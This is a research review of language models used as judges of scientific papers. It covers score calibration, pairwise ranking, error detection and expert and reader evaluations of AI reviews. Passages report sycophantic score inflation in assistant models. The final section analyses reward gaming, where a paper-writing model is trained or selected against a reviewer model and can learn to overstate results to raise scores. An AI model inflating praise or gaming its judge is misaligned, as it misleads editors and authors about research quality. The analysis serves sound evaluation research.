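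Rescaling can't help a judge that gives weak and strong papers nearly the same score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text. Stretching that 0.2-point range to match the human range would mostly enlarge noise. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found a similar pattern in reviews written entirely by language models. Their scores were too high at every level of quality and rose little as quality improved.

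A single correction for the whole conference also leaves gaps between model and human scores that vary by subject. After Qin and colleagues rescaled the scores of four models, all four still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than human reviewers did, and rated papers on AI ethics and society higher. A trained judge can learn a separate standard for each subject, but a prompted judge would need rated examples from each subject to do the same.

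### Leniency from training as an assistant

Companies train chatbots to be agreeable, which may make them less likely to give low scores. Akella and colleagues suggest that sycophancy led their nine models to overrate weak papers. This explanation is plausible, and the inflation can be large. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the model's ratings of 1,441 ICLR and NeurIPS papers averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human ratings. Of 168 ICLR 2023 papers with a human average of 6.0, the model gave 95 an 8.

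The tone of the prompt also affects scores. Qin and colleagues used a sceptical prompt to instruct DeepSeek-V3.2 to question assumptions and look for missing evidence, but not to lower scores mechanically. Its average score was still 0.58 points lower than with the neutral prompt. We would expect this if part of the inflation comes from a default attitude towards authors.

But training a model as an assistant doesn't necessarily make it a lenient judge. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared several assistants' scores with human ratings at three conferences. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.45 points too low at ICLR 2023 and 0.54 too low at ICLR 2025. GPT-5.4-mini was too harsh at all three conferences. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez likewise found no significant inflation in the scores that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers.

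Models may also inflate scores because of their training data. Most of the papers in it were probably published by a journal or conference, so a model may rate an ordinary submission as acceptable. Researchers could separate this cause from sycophancy by having the same model rate papers before and after its training as an assistant. Akella and colleagues tested only models that had already had that training, so sycophancy remains a conjecture. Whichever cause is right, rescaling would remove leniency that is the same size on every paper.

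### Better ranking

Rank correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so a gap in rank correlation needs another explanation. Qin and colleagues' SciBERT predictor, trained on several thousand examples of ICLR reviewers' ratings, reached a rank correlation of 0.607 with the human ratings, compared with 0.423 for the best of the ten DeepSeek prompts. SciBERT predicted the reviewers' preferences better even though it is tiny by current standards and DeepSeek-V3.2 is far better at mathematics and programming.

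Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the overall level of a judge's scores either. Training raised it by 13 points in the latest test of Scientific Judge, which predicts which of two papers has more citations. Part of that gain may come from the model answering more consistently when the two papers are swapped, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders.

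The published scores put limits on how much of the gain this can explain. On every pair that a model fails, it gets at most one of its two answers right. Its accuracy on single answers is therefore at least its published score *s* and at most halfway between *s* and 100%:

$$s \;\le\; \text{accuracy on single answers} \;\le\; \frac{1+s}{2}$$

| Model and test | Prompted score | Highest possible single-answer accuracy, prompted | Trained score (lowest possible single-answer accuracy) |
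|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, citations | 5.3% | 52.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, citations | 69.7% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ICLR ratings | 1.6% | 50.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ICLR ratings | 42.6% | 71.3% | 85.4% |

On the ICLR pairs, training must have raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's single answers by at least 14 points, so greater consistency can't explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, since an unreadable answer presumably counts as wrong.

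For Qwen3-30B on citations, the ranges overlap, and the published scores don't rule out that the entire gain came from consistency. That seems unlikely, because the prompted model would have to have given contradictory answers on roughly 86% or more of the pairs it failed. Publishing the accuracy for each order separately would show whether it did.

### Comparing papers instead of scoring them

Perhaps prompted models can distinguish better papers from worse ones but don't express the difference well as a number. If so, asking them a different question would fix the problem without training. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a system that takes this approach.

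GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, acts as an area chair who can accept only one of two papers. It reads the title, abstract, captions and main text of both, writes two sentences on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and chooses one. The system draws pairs at random and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices to give each paper a quality score. It then accepts the highest-scoring papers, matching the number the conference accepted.

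Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 7,158 papers from ICLR 2024 and judged each method by the average number of citations of the papers it accepted. With about 1,000 comparisons, most papers appear in none of them and the system does little better than chance. Improvement slows beyond about 100,000 comparisons, when each paper has appeared in an average of 28. The largest run used 3 million comparisons and cost roughly $1,350.

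| Method | Average citations of accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 20.0 |
| Pairwise comparison, keeping the conference's mix of subjects | 19.0 |
| ICLR's human reviewers | 19.4 |
| Ratings by GPT-4o mini | 11.4 |
| Random choice | 8.6 |

In the rating method, three simulated reviewers assess a paper and a fourth model call combines their reviews into one rating from 1 to 10. Most of the results were 6 or 7, so many papers close to the cut-off must have had the same score. The comparison with the pairwise method isn't quite fair, however, because the rating method uses four requests per paper, about 29,000 in all, while the largest pairwise run uses about 100 times as many. Averaging many ratings of each paper might also have broken the ties.

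*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested comparison against human scores and reached a different conclusion. In its recalibration control, the advantage of comparison came from where the scores fall on the scale, not from the order of the papers, and it disappeared at each method's own base rate. This supports the first explanation in the table, that comparing papers helps mainly because it avoids a badly calibrated scale. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) recommends comparisons for the same reason, since they depend less on how a particular model or prompt uses the scale.

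The two results don't necessarily conflict, because citations and human scores measure different things. The pairwise system's ranking correlated at only 0.24 with human ratings at ICLR 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which rated papers from the same conference one at a time, reached between 0.32 and 0.42. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much newer model, this gap is weak evidence about whether comparing papers works better than rating them singly. But the pairwise system's low correlation shows that comparing papers is not enough to produce close agreement with reviewers.

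Zhang and colleagues point out that their system accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR's reviewers accepted, about the same as the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. But ICLR accepted a larger share of the papers in their data than the NeurIPS committees did, so more overlap is likely by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.14 for their system, calculated from their table of decisions, and 0.34 for the two committees.

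*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model to choose between papers, then uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn those choices into a ranking. If this method outperforms prompted models that score papers one at a time, the gain could come from the training, the comparison, or both.

#### Side effects of the pairwise system

The pairwise system accepted 56% of robotics papers and 12% of learning theory papers, while the reviewers accepted 32% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini may rate applied work higher because its training data contains a lot of it, or that it may be unable to follow difficult mathematics.

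The format probably doesn't cause this preference. Qin and colleagues' four models scored papers one at a time, and they also rated learning theory low and work on AI and society high compared with the human reviewers.

Papers at the top of the pairwise ranking were also more similar to other submissions than human reviewers' top choices were. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour at the same conference. The distance was greater for the human reviewers' choices at all five conferences, but the difference was statistically significant at only three.

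Papers from prestigious institutions also ranked higher with the system than with reviewers. At ICLR 2023, ten institutions supplied 43.8% of the system's top papers, compared with 27.0% of the reviewers'. The prompt has no field for authors or institutions, so the difference probably comes from the papers' topics, style or scale of experiments.

### Reviewers' habits and surface cues

A judge trained on ratings learns whatever predicts them, including reactions that have little to do with the quality of the research. Qin and colleagues found such patterns when they subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. After adjusting for subject, authors and SciBERT's predicted rating, the difference was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest. It was 0.10 to 0.29 points lower for papers with many formulas.

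Either the models give higher scores to papers with long titles, or the reviewers give them lower ones. In either case, a judge trained on reviews would learn how reviewers treat long titles and match their ratings more closely, without understanding the research any better.

Simple characteristics of papers and their authors could explain a large part of the ranking gap. Qin and colleagues fitted a linear model to 16 of them, including title length, number of authors and the appendix's share of the paper. The model explained 21% of the variance in DeepSeek-V3.2's errors and 34% in Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Correcting DeepSeek's scores for both their overall level and these characteristics would reduce its mean squared error from 1.27 to about 1.00, nearly the same as SciBERT's 0.98.

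This correction is a small form of training, because it uses the human ratings to set 17 numbers. The calculation shows that a judge could make up most of the difference without following any of the paper's arguments. It doesn't show that SciBERT relies on the same characteristics, and some of them may carry information about the research. A long appendix, for instance, may contain additional experiments.

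The evidence on Scientific Judge is more favourable to training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* includes one test with 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same faculty member and come from the same subfield and quarter, and another with 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on these tests, so they hadn't just learned which authors or subjects are popular. The tests don't control for style, though.

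Training on citations also improved Qwen3-30B's predictions of Altmetric scores, from 78.1% to 86.3%. These scores measure attention on social media, in the news and in other online sources. Scientific Judge therefore learned partly to predict which papers get attention, whether or not the research is good.

Prompted judges have surface preferences of their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language-model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. The acceptance rates alone don't show whether the reviewers preferred machine-written prose or the papers differed in quality. If the reviewers did prefer machine-written prose, training on human reviews might weaken that preference, which would be a real improvement in judging.

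### Weak or old comparison models

A trained judge can also look good because it is compared with weak models. In the latest results for Scientific Judge, the 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.7%, which is 14 points above DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, 6 above GLM-5.1, 4 above MiniMax-M3 and 1 above GPT-5.4. The apparent benefit of training therefore ranges from large to almost none, depending on which model is used for comparison.

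In computer science, the field closest to ICLR, GPT-5.4 did better than the trained Qwen3-30B. It was right on 87.5% of the 248 pairs, compared with 83.5%, a difference of ten pairs, though memorization may have helped it. Scientific Judge's overall lead comes from mathematics and physics, and most of its training data came from physics.

Qin and colleagues' experiment is also limited because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of the four large prompted models on citations. A stronger model might come closer to SciBERT's rank correlation of 0.607. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 reached 0.60 on ICLR 2026 papers, though the sample was only 50 papers and the margin of error was wide.

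### What better general models would change

Any advantage trained judges have because they were compared with weak general models will shrink as general models improve. Inconsistency between the two presentation orders should also decrease, as it already does from the small Qwen2.5 models to the large ones. Leniency now depends on which model one chooses.

Even a more capable model needs to be given information about how a particular conference scores papers. A judge trained on ICLR's 2024 scale would also have needed a correction when the conference changed its permitted ratings for 2026. A few dozen recent ratings should be enough to adjust either kind of judge's scores to the right level.

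Trained judges are most likely to keep their advantage in knowing what a particular group of reviewers prefers, because much of that is convention that nobody can deduce from the paper. To measure this advantage, researchers could rescale a current general model's scores with a few dozen rated papers, then compare its rank correlation with that of a judge trained on thousands of reviews from the same conference. The papers should be newer than both models. Qin and colleagues' data come closest to such a test, but they cover only one trained predictor, and the papers are from 2024.

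## Whether the reviews find real errors and help readers

A judge's agreement with reviewers' scores doesn't establish whether it can find a paper's main flaw or write useful criticism. GPT-5, for example, seems to score papers badly but write useful criticism. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds of them, although the conference accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Yet the organisers of AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, built a reviewing system on the same model, and more than half of survey respondents found its reviews useful.

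To measure the value of a review's criticism, researchers need a standard other than reviewers' scores. Some plant errors in papers and count how many a judge finds. Others ask experts to check each criticism in a review, or ask readers which review they prefer.

### Planted errors

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error in each and asked GPT-4 whether any of the claims were false. One paper claimed that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes at least √m comparisons in the worst case, although binary search needs only about log *m*. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, takes this as a sign that models detect errors about as well as human experts.

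Ordinary reviewers may do much worse than that. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a paper about an experiment at the machine learning conference ICML, cites an earlier test in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. But those reviewers had to write full reviews, whereas Liu and Shah told GPT-4 to check the claims of a very short paper, so the two results don't show whether GPT-4 is better, or by how much.

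#### Contradictions of different severity

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences. To separate serious errors from trivial ones, they first had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each paper into a graph that links its main claims to lesser claims, evidence, methods and experimental details. A point's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. A language model then rewrote one passage at each distance to create a contradiction, using a separate copy of the paper for each.

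The judges had to write an ordinary review, with no hint that the paper contained a planted error. Teo and colleagues' own system uses Claude Sonnet 4 without further training. It reads the main text three times, first for an outline, then for detailed notes on the evidence and possible weaknesses, and finally to write the review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of the four mentioned it.

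Teo and colleagues' system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three earlier systems. All the systems found fewer contradictions further from the main claims, which suggests that the graph measures severity. But the earlier systems used GPT models, and when Teo and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 into one of them, it found considerably more errors, though still fewer than their own system. The number of errors found therefore depends on both the model and the instructions.

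OpenAI's o3 classified each review by whether it mentioned the contradiction. In a check, o3 recognised 86.8% of the correct detections and almost never reported one in an unaltered paper, so the true detection rates are probably slightly higher than the published ones. However, the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, since people who read 50 of them thought that 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences.

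#### Five kinds of error at AAAI

The AAAI-26 organisers ran a similar test of their reviewing system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The system reviewed papers from the previous year's conference with 783 planted errors of five kinds, and the organisers compared it with a single prompt that asked for a review. Their system examines a paper in five stages, one for each kind of error, then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. It can run Python code to check mathematics and search the web for earlier work.

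| Kind of error | Planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, such as how the paper defines its problem | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance, such as its place among earlier work | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The staged system found 21 percentage points more of the errors, with no change to any model's weights. So if a trained judge outperforms a single prompt, better instructions and tools might have produced the same gain without training. Neither Biswas and colleagues nor Teo and colleagues tested a judge trained on reviews.

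The system did worst on errors of significance, partly because it discarded some of the errors it had found. The significance stage caught 53% of them, but the final review included only 45%.

#### What the detection rates leave out

A detection rate depends on which errors the researchers plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes some as small as "affect" in place of "effect", or a reference to the wrong figure. A judge that missed these but caught a false theorem would score poorly despite being a good reviewer.

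For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so different systems often miss different errors. The seven that every system missed were deleted passages. A judge can sometimes catch a changed number because it conflicts with a table elsewhere in the paper, but to notice a missing passage it has to know what a complete paper would contain.

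Litvak did not count false positives, which are criticisms of things that aren't wrong. The omission matters most for the pooled result, because combining several reviews also combines their false positives.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that models detected fewer errors, and their scores rose slightly, when they were given a paper's figures as well as its text. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) reach the conclusion stated in the title.

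### Real errors and false alarms

Results are worse on naturally occurring errors than on planted ones. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected papers withdrawn from arXiv, along with the comments explaining why they were withdrawn. On these papers, Teo and colleagues' system identified the stated problem in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar problem also counted. The three earlier systems scored 2% to 9% on the stricter count and 5% to 18% on the looser one.

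Part of the drop from 70% is due to subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning. The strict count also excludes some near misses. One withdrawal comment cited a flaw in "Lemma 9", and the review had said that the correctness of Lemma 9 was not convincingly established, but o3 did not count this as an exact match. Even with the looser count, the system missed the known problem in about three-quarters of the papers.

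Models and people may also notice different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found 13 contradictions in published papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of these, and the other models found none. But GPT-5 found five contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. The evaluator's 13 contradictions hardly affected the papers' reliability, so missing them was not a serious failure.

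A model that reports errors everywhere would do well in any test that counts only detections. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three reported clear errors in most of the articles. Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every article, and gpt-oss-120b for over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. The number of reported errors depended much more on the model than on the journal. A check of 30 articles found two plausible errors, both too complex to confirm.

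An editor learns little from such warnings. Suppose one paper in ten contains a clear error. A model that flags all of these papers and 90% of the sound ones would flag 910 out of 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain an error. A warning would therefore raise the probability of an error only from 10% to 11%.

### Experts' checks of single criticisms

Someone who knows the subject has to compare a criticism with the paper to tell whether it is right. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), fifteen graduate students in AI spent 244 hours doing this for 657 points from human reviews of 40 ICLR papers. They called a weakness misinformed if it was wrong or had a false premise, and a question misinformed if the paper already answered it. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

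A judge trained to imitate reviews therefore learns from many mistaken criticisms. Having a language model remove them first might help, but the eight models in this study were not very good at finding them. Their F1 scores for finding misinformed points were between 0.38 and 0.48, and their kappas with the experts were between 0.26 and 0.38.

The models did better on reasoned criticisms when they checked each premise separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on these rose from 0.14 to 0.47. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies also helped a little. The study excluded reasoning models, so newer models may do better. The experts also agreed moderately with one another, with a median Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa) of 0.49.

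The share of human criticisms found to be wrong depends on how one treats doubtful cases. In PaperCritic's data, the share that Ryu and colleagues labelled "not sound" was three times as high as the share found wrong in *ReviewScore*, but they counted uncertain criticisms as not sound and included many written by GPT-5.2. *ReviewScore* counted criticisms in the middle of its scale as acceptable.

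#### Nature papers and 45 scientists

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the same idea to human and machine reviews together. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers.

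GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the version of the paper that the human reviewers had seen. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
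|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer.

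The review format probably favoured the models. The models could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. The study describes this limit as a stricter standard for the models, but it also made them leave out minor points that would have lowered their percentages. The result reverses when comparing the number of useful criticisms instead of the percentage. In the pooled ratings, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three conditions, and GPT-5.2 made 259.

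The models' advantage also comes mainly from the ratings of significance, which were the least reliable. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, far less often than on its correctness. This disagreement adds noise, which would not by itself favour the models across 82 papers. The ratings could favour the models if the scientists shared a preference for more elaborate presentation, because each of the models' points came with quotations and comments.

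A single model raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human reviewer (26%). About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Including one model in a group of reviewers therefore adds new, mostly valid points.

Replacing all the human reviewers with models would lose many of their criticisms. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. The models also repeated each other more often. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The scientists' comments also showed 16 recurring weaknesses in the models' reviews. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material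 spread over many files, and treating minor issues as serious.

### Which reviews readers prefer

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for machine reviews. They run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026, for which they had 134 human reviews.

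In one version of the experiment, Claude received the anonymised paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In another, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the reviews. It first selected the topics relevant to each paper, so that figures, for instance, would not count if the paper had none. Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews.

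According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors did so 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 verdicts, but the editors' result comes from only ten papers and three people. King and Worthington also report that Claude fabricated no sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

#### The objections

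Musgrave, a political scientist, argues in his newsletter that the paper is interesting but claims too much. He mainly objects that the judges saw only the reviews, not the papers, so they could prefer a review for its form even if its criticisms were poor. He writes that the study had no placebo test to separate form from substance, although King and Worthington acknowledge that models tend to prefer text by other models. He also objects to scoring reviews against a list of topics, because a good reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter most for a decision.

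King and Worthington describe the kind of test that Musgrave says is missing. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 preferred that style, and they also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These checks address style and accuracy, but not whether a long, complete review is better than a short one that identifies the decisive flaw. Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper and found its criticisms pointed and useful, though no substitute for human judgement.

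GPT-5.5's choice of the AI review in 100% of cases could mean that the AI review was always better, or that GPT-5.5 responded to some feature that all AI reviews share, such as covering every topic. The editors' verdicts make it unlikely that the preference is only a model favoring model-written text. They can't rule out a preference for thoroughness, which editors may share.

The low rate of incorrect claims also conflicts with *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where all three models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer. King and Worthington used a later Claude model and papers from different fields, and either could explain the difference. The checking also differed, since only the study of *Nature* papers had specialists rate every criticism.

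Other comparisons of journal reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In interim results from a study of BMJ journals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, AI reviews scored 4.0 for constructiveness and human reviews scored 3.0.

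None of these preferences shows that a review made the paper better. King and Worthington did not measure how much the papers improved after revision. They also warn that widespread use of AI reviews could make research more uniform, which fits the heavy overlap between different models' criticisms.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26 tested AI reviews on papers that were still awaiting a decision. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one review from the organisers' system, clearly labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and it did not replace a human reviewer. Biswas and colleagues report that the system produced all the reviews in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper.

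The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee decisions. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They also led by 0.61 points for raising points the respondent had not considered, and by about half a point for suggestions on presentation and research design.

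Respondents rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

These answers come from volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because the human reviews came with ratings that could lead to rejection. This motive is less likely to have influenced committee members. About 47% of them agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

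Only 14% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. Because every paper received an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

### Human scores as a target or a stand-in

Whether a judge should match human scores depends on what the scores are for. If a conference wants to know which papers its reviewers will like, their ratings are the right target, even though they are noisy. Ratings also cover a paper's importance, which no one can test by planting an error or looking up an answer. Teo and colleagues' system focuses more on validity than human reviewers do, and less on novelty and clarity. They consider this a useful addition to human review, but they still compare the system's scores with human ones because they would see a complete divergence from human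 judgement as a problem.

The opposing view is that scores are only a noisy stand-in for what a reviewer is supposed to establish. Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic on soundness alone because they think the other qualities reviewers rate, such as interest and clarity, are subjective.

The agreement figures partly support this choice. The three experts who checked PaperCritic's data gave soundness ratings that correlated at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.18 to 0.41 for two ICLR reviewers' overall ratings. Experts seem to agree more about whether a criticism is right than about how good a paper is, although the measures aren't quite the same and the criticisms come from just seven papers.

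Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, suggest dividing the work along these lines. They had GPT-4o review papers presented at two finance meetings in 2024, then checked which ones appeared in the top three finance journals over the next two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there, after adjusting for the authors' reputation. All of this predictive value came from its judgements of correctness and exposition, and none from its judgements of originality and significance. GPT-5's reviews showed the same pattern.

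Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. The first claim goes further than their evidence, because publication is another human judgment, and a model could predict it by recognising careful, well-written papers without detecting any errors. The second claim fits the complaints at AAAI-26, but a model that can't predict finance editors' taste may still recognise an important result.

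The choice of standard matters a good deal for Weng and colleagues' claim. They compared CycleReviewer with prompted models only on reviewers' ratings and conference decisions, so their results don't show which judge would find more of a paper's errors.

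## What happens when papers are written to suit the judge

The agreement figures so far come from papers written for human reviewers. In such papers, good research usually comes with outward signs, such as knowledge of earlier work and confident writing, so a judge can predict ratings partly from these signs. The prediction fails once someone learns to produce the signs without doing good research. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, describe this risk with Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

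A judge at a conference may score each paper only once, and authors have to guess what it rewards. A reward model is far more exposed to gaming, because another model is trained to raise the scores it gives. Each round of training moves CycleResearcher towards whatever CycleReviewer scored well, whether or not the high scores were deserved.

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Best-of-N selection can fit papers to a judge without training the model that writes them. Weng and colleagues had the smallest CycleResearcher, with 12 billion parameters, generate up to 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. With 100 papers to choose from, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers from major conferences. The harshest simulated reviewer's score rose most, from 3.52 to 6.01, while the most generous one's rose from 6.72 to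 8.02.

Scores would rise somewhat even if all 100 papers were equally good. Suppose that the judge's score *s* is the draft's quality *q* plus an error *e* that has nothing to do with quality. The draft with the highest score is probably a little better than the others, but the judge has probably also overrated it. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is

$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta s$$

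Here Δ*s* is the gain in score, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of quality and error among the drafts.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the error has one of 0.6. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.67. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the score by about 1.7 points, close to the rise that Weng and colleagues found. The fraction in the formula is 0.09/0.45, or one fifth, so quality rises by only about 0.3 points and the rest is error. With 10 drafts instead of 100, the score would rise by 1.0 and quality by 0.2. More drafts increase both gains but don't change their ratio.

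A judge that does well on conference submissions can do much worse at this task, because drafts by one model probably differ less in quality than submissions by thousands of authors. If the quality of submissions had a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores from the judge in this example would correlate with quality at 0.86 among submissions but only 0.45 among the drafts.

In this simple model, selection still improves the papers slightly. Training can do harm, because some of a judge's errors are systematic. If overstated results raise the score, the writing model can learn to overstate them, which makes its papers worse even as their scores improve.

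### What experts thought of the selected papers

Weng and colleagues asked three experts in language processing, all experienced reviewers, to rate papers by ICLR's 2024 guidelines. Each expert read the anonymised main text of ten CycleResearcher papers, selected by the best-of-100 method, and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
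| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 (ICLR 2024) |
| Preprints or submissions | 5.24 (preprints) | 5.5 (ICLR 2024 submissions) |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.36 | not rated |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted ones, while the human ratings put them 1.6 points below.

The three experts may have been stricter than the ICLR reviewers who rated the accepted papers. The papers by The AI Scientist offer a partial check, since the experts rated them 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did. If the experts were 0.7 points too strict on every paper, the corrected rating for the selected papers would be about 5.5, which is average for ICLR submissions and still 0.9 points below accepted papers. That is about 0.15 points above CycleReviewer's score for unselected drafts, so less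 than a tenth of the 1.66-point rise would be a real improvement.

This last figure is uncertain. The unselected drafts' score of 5.36 may be too high, because CycleResearcher had already learned from CycleReviewer's scores. In that case, more of the gain from selection would be real. Human ratings of some unselected drafts would have settled this. The samples are also small, and the three experts may not have read the same ten papers, because Weng and colleagues matched papers to each expert's interests.

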